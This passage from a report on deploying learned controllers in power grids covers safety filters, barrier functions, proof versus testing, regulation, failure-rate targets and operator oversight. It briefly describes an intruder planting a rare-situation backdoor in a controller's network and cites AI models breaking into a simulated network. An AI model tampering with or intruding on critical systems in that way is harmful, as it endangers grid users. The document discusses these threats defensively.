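A filter gives little protection if it relies on the same false measurements as the controller. In the earlier example, where a voltage of 0.97 appears as 1.07, the filter would approve the harmful tap change because it too predicts a voltage of 1.00. It would even block the right decision, doing nothing, because the voltage would appear to stay above its limit. An operator who sees the same measurements would probably make the same mistakes.

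The filter could allow for errors by requiring an action to be safe for every state that fits the readings. With ordinary errors of 0.003, it would accept predicted voltages between 0.953 and 1.047. But with the errors of up to 0.1 that Chung and Zhang allowed, the true voltage could be anywhere in a range 0.2 wide. The permitted range is 0.1 wide, so the filter could never approve any action.

Independent measurements help more. In Xia's tests, a few customer meters that the attacker did not control exposed most of the unsafe requests. Limiting how fast the tap changer can move also helps, because the limit does not depend on voltage readings. If the tap changer may move only two steps per hour, the true voltage falls to 0.9575 in the first hour, which is still acceptable, and leaves the permitted range in the second. This gives operators some time to notice the error, but the same limit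 would delay the response to a voltage that really was too high.

### When no safe action remains

A filter can also reject every option. In the three-line example, a storm leaves two lines carrying 120 MW each, above their limit of 100 MW. If the city's gas plant is out of order and no topology action helps, every available action leaves an overload. If the filter then does nothing, the cascade continues. Cutting off 40 MW of demand is better because it keeps most of the city supplied.

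The safeguard therefore needs an order of priority, with controlled disconnection of customers as a last resort. A controller trained in Grid2Op cannot learn to use that last resort, because the episode ends as soon as any load is disconnected, so engineers would have to add it separately.

It is better to keep the grid out of such situations, which is the purpose of a control barrier function. It measures the distance to danger, *h*, and limits how quickly that distance may shrink:

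$$h(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t)\qquad\qquad 0<\alpha\le1$$

If *h* is the spare capacity on the busiest line, now 20 MW, and α is 0.25, the controller must leave at least 15 MW after the next step and 11.25 MW after the following one. The margin never becomes negative as long as some available action always satisfies the condition. Proving that such an action always exists is the difficult part, particularly when an outage can remove the whole margin at once. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini observe in their survey that safeguards of this kind shift the burden of proof to verifying the barrier function.

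### The dispute over proof and testing

In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) argues for formal proof because he considers testing fundamentally inadequate for critical infrastructure. He directs Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He argues that testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible situations, such as a transformer overheating in a heatwave just as clouds reduce solar output. Fixes can also cause new failures, for example when a rule against shutting down plants at times of high demand prevents a necessary emergency shutdown. Finally, observing a system in particular conditions doesn't establish how it will behave in all conditions.

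Dalrymple proposes that AI systems produce both a specialised controller and a proof that it stays within defined limits. A separate program would check the proof before anyone used the controller. He accepts that the guarantee holds only while the real grid matches the mathematical model, so operators would monitor whether the two still match.

The case for formal proofs is strongest for deliberate attacks. Random tests can estimate an upper limit on the rate of random failures, but an attacker looks for an input that nobody tested. A proof covers that input if it is in the specified set. Writing a proof also requires stating its assumptions, which others can then examine.

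The opposing argument relies on limits that verification researchers themselves acknowledge. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini list the mismatch between models and reality as an open problem, and most methods assume that the model is known or accurate. In the earlier example, where failures missing from the simulator cause a blackout in 1% of weeks, a perfect proof would lower the upper limit on the total blackout rate only from 1.1% to 1%. On this view, the effort would be better spent finding out what the model leaves out.

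Monitoring only partly answers this objection. It can show that demand has left the range covered by the proof, and a conventional controller can then take over. But in Virginia, monitoring could not have revealed the rule for disconnecting data centres until the third voltage drop triggered it. Developers can include some uncertainty in the proof, for example by letting a relay's threshold lie anywhere between 1.05 and 1.15, but they first have to know that the relay exists. Wider ranges also make proofs harder to find.

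The dispute matters less for narrow claims. Proving that a filter never passes on more than two tap changes per hour requires no model of the grid, and the filter is much simpler than the neural network it supervises. To prove that the controller will prevent blackouts, engineers would need an accurate model of nearly everything connected to the grid. They can aim for the first kind of proof now, but they still need tests and field data to find out whether two tap changes per hour is a good limit.

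## Evidence required before a learned controller runs a real grid

Power companies use machine learning widely, but mostly for tasks where someone can catch a mistake before it affects the grid. Regulators are only starting to ask what evidence a company should provide before it gives such a system more authority.

### Where learned systems are in use

New York's utilities use AI to predict outages and electricity demand, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of recent reporting. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, uses it for customer service, mapping and inspections, and to find equipment problems early. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone data when managing vegetation. National Grid's GridCARE system helps find room on the grid for large new customers.

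In control rooms, AI usually advises human operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes software that gives operators real-time recommendations. The paper surveys applications across the industry, so some of those it lists may not be in daily use. Texas RE (2026), which oversees reliability standards in the same region, also presents AI as applied statistics that supports human decisions.

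Some automatic control exists inside individual devices. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), describes local controllers that run small, pre-trained models to detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Huffman (2025), in *TAIGR*, reports that modern relays are also gaining AI features that automate certain controls.

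*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. This funding does not show that any control room uses the tools. Department officials also credit AI with finding weak points in the grid, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), but that is analysis and does not involve controlling the grid.

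None of these documented uses puts a neural network in charge of switching transmission lines. *Organising AI for safety* (Gazos, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) found that the use of AI was still mostly at the research stage even in microgrids, where a mistake would affect fewer people.

Utilities may also own AI they did not set out to buy, because suppliers build it into existing products. Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* sorts grid software into four groups: "traditional" (no AI), "emerging" (AI planned or in development), "hybrid" (connected to an outside AI platform) and "native" (AI built into the core). These labels don't indicate how much authority the AI has. A native demand forecasting tool may never affect a switch directly, while a hybrid system could send commands.

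### What utilities can account for

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations. Utility Dive's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that the utilities had 60 days, until mid-November, to reply. They also had to disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) says utilities will have to report twice a year.

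The commission's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so the inventory would include both an outage forecast and a controller that opens lines. The inventory will show regulators where AI is in use, but they would need test results to learn how well it works.

Many utilities may struggle to supply the required evidence. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why.

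For a grid controller, the first two mainly require keeping records. At each five-minute step, a log could store the readings, the version of the network, its ranked actions and the operator's decision. If each entry holds 2,000 numbers of eight bytes each, a year of logs takes about 1.7 gigabytes. If engineers also keep every version of the network, they can run the version in use at the time on the same readings and reproduce its ranking. Finding out why the network preferred one action is harder, and the "what-if" explanations described earlier explain only part of this.

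### European requirements

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the supply of electricity. It defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A program that proposes topology actions to prevent overloads probably qualifies, and Tjhay and colleagues describe this kind of work as high-risk. The classification is less clear for a program that switches the same lines only to reduce energy losses.

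Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Suppliers must also protect these systems against inputs designed to cause mistakes, tampering with training data, attacks on confidential information and flaws in the model.

As Tjhay and colleagues point out, the Act does not specify how to measure robustness. It also does not address resilience. They consulted ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on the robustness of neural networks, which defines useful properties such as stability (whether the output stays the same when the input changes slightly) and reachability (whether the system can end up in a failure state). But the standard mainly suits programs that classify or predict, and it has no performance measures for these properties, so they devised the measures described earlier.

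An amendment gave suppliers of this kind of system until 2 December 2027, rather than August 2026, to meet their duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 partly because the supporting technical standards were late. Once finished, those standards could specify how to test a controller without setting an acceptable failure rate.

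Under the Act as adopted, providers of AI for electricity supply can assess their own compliance without an outside assessor. Much therefore depends on what evidence grid operators demand before they buy.

### North American standards and official guidance

The United States has no equivalent law for AI in electricity supply, but its grid operators already work under binding reliability standards. NERC writes and enforces them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them and oversees their enforcement, under a section of the Federal Power Act that the Federal Register (2026) summarises. Several would apply to a learned controller:

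- **TOP-001** requires transmission operators to make sure that someone assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. A controller that acts every five minutes could change the grid several times between assessments.
- **PER-003** requires certified operators in real-time control positions, so a controller could not simply replace them.
- **CIP-010** requires companies to record the configuration of important control systems and manage any changes. Installing a retrained network would presumably count as a change.

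None of these standards sets a test for a neural network's decisions, so a company could comply with all of them and still use a controller that fails in a big storm.

The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC deals with AI directly, but it is voluntary. The two agencies wrote it with seven others from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK, and NSA (2025) announced its release in December 2025. They advise companies to check whether an established tool would do the job before choosing AI. They also warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The controllers trained in Grid2Op are not language models, so only the first warning applies to them.

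The guidance also includes a fictional example of how to assess a product. A company wants AI to detect generator failures 30 days ahead, and it writes down its requirements before it decides. These include that the data must use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth and that false alarms must be rare. A buyer of a grid controller could likewise set a limit on harmful recommendations in advance.

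Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR), a national programme that Idaho National Laboratory launched in 2025, could eventually supply some of the evidence. Huffman reports that many suppliers at its first workshop acknowledged they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI products. TAIGR is voluntary and follows the model of CyTRICS, a US programme that tests industrial control systems for security flaws. A related project, AMARANTH, funded by the Department of Energy, addresses the industry's concerns about AI safety and resilience.

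The laboratory has a full-scale test grid that runs at up to 138 kilovolts. Engineers could use it to see how real switches and relays respond to a controller's commands, which no power flow simulator can show. But the test grid can't reproduce a cascade across hundreds of substations, so it would complement large simulations. As of August 2025, TAIGR's working groups still had to develop their test procedures.

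### Threats that the evidence must cover

Suppose an operator wants to use a learned controller on a grid with 118 substations. Tjhay and colleagues describe how such a controller would assist a human dispatcher in a control room, who checks the grid every five minutes and tries to anticipate problems a few hours ahead. The controller recommends an action, with its predicted effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher can accept the recommendation, ask for an explanation or look for another action.

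The evidence would have to cover at least these threats:

| Threat | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| Loss of any single component | Simulation of every such loss, in every grid arrangement the controller may use |
| Storms that disconnect several lines | Random runs at realistic rates, and searches with learned opponents |
| Missing, late or false readings | Attacks on the measurements that pass the operator's own data checks |
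| Equipment behaviour missing from the simulator | Hardware tests and shadow operation |
| Tampering with the network, its training data or its commands | Security tests and a record of every change |

Most research on grid controllers leaves out the last threat. Tjhay and colleagues, for example, attack only the measurements because they expect secure computer systems to protect the controller and its commands. That assumption is becoming harder to defend. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two AI models had broken into a hardened simulated company network unaided, although the network had no active defenders.

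An intruder with access to the controller's neural network could alter it to misbehave only in one rare situation, which random tests would probably miss. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight, lets the operator confirm that the network in the control room is the one that passed the tests. The fingerprint will still match if the tampering happened before the tests, so the developer also has to control who can change the training data.

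### Who sets the acceptable failure rate

The AI Act and the NERC standards above don't set an acceptable failure rate for a controller. The N-1 rule can't provide one either, because it is a pass-or-fail test that doesn't account for how likely each outage is.

Other industries do set numerical limits on dangerous failures. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four levels of reliability by the number of dangerous failures permitted per hour of continuous operation. The table shows how many simulated weeks without a failure are needed to support a claim of each level with 95% confidence, assuming the runs are independent.

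| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Average time between failures, above | Clean weeks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 11 years | 1,800 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 114 years | 18,000 |
| 3 | 0.0000001 | 1,140 years | 180,000 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 11,400 years | 1.8 million |

At the solver speeds given earlier, one core could compute the power flows for 1.8 million weeks in only about ten days. But more runs do not cover what the simulator omits, so claims about the higher levels would need a much more complete model of the grid than anyone has.

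A single rate also treats all failures alike. Losing 200 MW for an hour once a year deprives customers of an average of 200 megawatt-hours a year. Losing 20,000 MW for ten hours once in a thousand years gives the same average, but it would shut down hospitals, trains and water pumps across a country. Separate limits for local outages and widespread blackouts make sense.

The energy regulator is the best candidate to approve these numbers, because a supplier has a commercial interest in a lenient limit and the grid operator does not bear most of the cost of a blackout. Ideally, the regulator would approve them before testing begins, so that nobody can adjust the limit to fit the results.

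### After retraining or a change in the grid

A controller can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because new data may stop resembling the data it was trained on. CISA and ASD's ACSC call this model drift. A new line, a group of data centres or several thousand new solar roofs could cause it. Retraining may correct the drift, but the retrained controller then needs its own tests.

The AI Act, as adopted, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system keeps learning in service, changes that the supplier planned and documented from the start do not count as substantial modifications. A supplier could try to describe monthly retraining as a planned change, but a retraining plan is not evidence of how the next version will behave.

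Simulated tests are quick to repeat, but if the operator wants three months of shadow operation for each version, it can approve at most four versions a year. A supplier that retrains every month will produce new versions faster than the operator can check them. The operator could install only some versions, or accept a shorter trial for small changes. To justify a shorter trial, it would need evidence that the change is small, such as a comparison of the old and new versions' decisions on thousands of recorded grid states.

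The grid changes almost every day because operators take lines out for maintenance, so reapproving the controller each time would be impossible. The approval should instead cover a stated range of conditions, for example up to three lines out of service and demand between 60% and 100% of the record high. Outside that range, the software should stop making recommendations and show the operator why.

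### Several operators with the same model

If neighbouring operators buy the same controller, they may also make the same mistake at the same moment. Reliability engineers often describe this with a factor β, the share of failures that have a common cause. If each of two operators has a probability *p* of failure in any week, the probability that both fail in the same week is roughly

$$P(\text{both})\approx\beta p+\big[(1-\beta)p\big]^2$$

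If *p* is 0.1% and the failures have no common cause, this happens about once in 19,000 years. If a tenth of them have a common cause, it happens about once in 190 years.

The damage would also be greater. An operator in trouble usually relies on its neighbours for spare power and information about the grid, and it would have neither if their controllers had failed too.

Power grids are the standard example of what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a tightly coupled system, in which one event quickly follows another, leaving little time to intervene. Gazos and colleagues think AI could loosen this coupling, because it can adapt to changing conditions within the limits of its training data, but they also expect AI to make interactions between components more complex. To judge how vulnerable a system is, they recommend checking, among other features, whether control is centralised. A single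 faulty update could affect five operators that share a supplier, even though their control may look decentralised.

Operators can reduce the risk by installing updates at different times. If one operator installs a new version a month before another, a fault that shows up within weeks will affect only the first. But a fault that appears only in a heatwave will still affect everyone. Buying from different suppliers also lowers β, but not to zero, since Pan and colleagues found that one opponent could defeat controllers from different teams.

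### Responsibility for an outage

A grid operator keeps its duties when it adds a supplier's controller. NERC's standards apply to the companies that own, operate or use the grid, so the operator would normally be fined for a violation even if the software caused it. The AI Act divides duties between the supplier, which must build and document a suitable system, and the company that uses it, which must follow the instructions and monitor the system.

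Customers have fewer options. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A person injured because of a defective controller could therefore claim against its maker, but a factory could not use the directive to recover lost production.

The operator and supplier can settle some of this in advance. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that companies define the responsibilities of the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any outside contractor. For a grid controller, the contract should state who approves updates, who keeps the logs and who may switch the controller off. Without the logs, the two companies could be unable to establish whether the controller gave bad advice or received bad data.

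Individual dispatchers also need protection. If managers ask for a written justification only when a dispatcher rejects a recommendation, accepting it becomes safer for the dispatcher's career, even if it harms the grid.

### Whether operators can still take over

Human approval is useful only if the dispatcher can recognise bad advice. Suppose the controller makes 20 recommendations a day and 1% of them would leave the grid unable to survive the next outage. A dispatcher who catches 90% of these lets one through every 50 days. After a year of mostly good advice, the same dispatcher may check less carefully and catch only half, which lets one through every ten days, five times as often, even though the controller has not become any worse.

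Dispatchers' skills also fade without practice. If a team of 25 dispatchers handles 100 overloads a year, each gets about four. If the controller handles 95 of them, each dispatcher gets one every five years, and it will probably be one the controller could not solve.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other sources, such as separate sensors or voltage readings, and giving them clear procedures for when the AI is wrong. Regular shifts without the controller would also help, and so would simulator practice that starts from the unusual substation arrangements the controller tends to create. Before approving the controller, the operator could test how well this preparation worked by switching the controller off without warning during simulated emergencies and recording how often the dispatchers keep the grid running.

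Training cannot preserve everything that human operators contribute. Gazos and colleagues argue that people contribute to safety by improvising and trying unplanned actions, and that current AI cannot do this. A company that cuts its control room staff because the controller usually works well enough would have less of that ability when an unfamiliar failure required it.

### The risk of refusing a useful controller

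No method prevents every blackout, so a fair test would compare the controller with the methods operators would keep using if it were rejected. Those methods also fail. Operators did not foresee the 2024 Balkan blackout, and German planners still search for topology actions by hand.

How sure an operator should be that a controller is good before adopting it depends on what the operator stands to gain and lose. Suppose a grid now has a major blackout every 30 years on average. With a good controller it would have one every 60 years, and with a bad one every ten. Over a decade, the good controller would prevent an average of 0.17 blackouts, while the bad one would cause 0.67 more. Because the possible loss is four times the possible gain, the operator should adopt the controller only if it is at least 80% sure the controller is good. Much less certainty is enough for a trial that limits the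 damage, for example one in which the controller only gives advice and the operator can drop it after the first serious mistake.

Few companies want to run that trial. Roberts (2026) observes in *Why can't utilities innovate?* that every utility would like to be third in line to try a new technology, so better software gets stuck in pilot projects. The first company pays for mistakes that later ones learn from for free. In the same interview, Quinn Nakayama of the Californian utility PG&E suggests paying someone to go first. For a grid controller, the payment could be conditional on the company publishing its logs, including the recommendations its dispatchers rejected.
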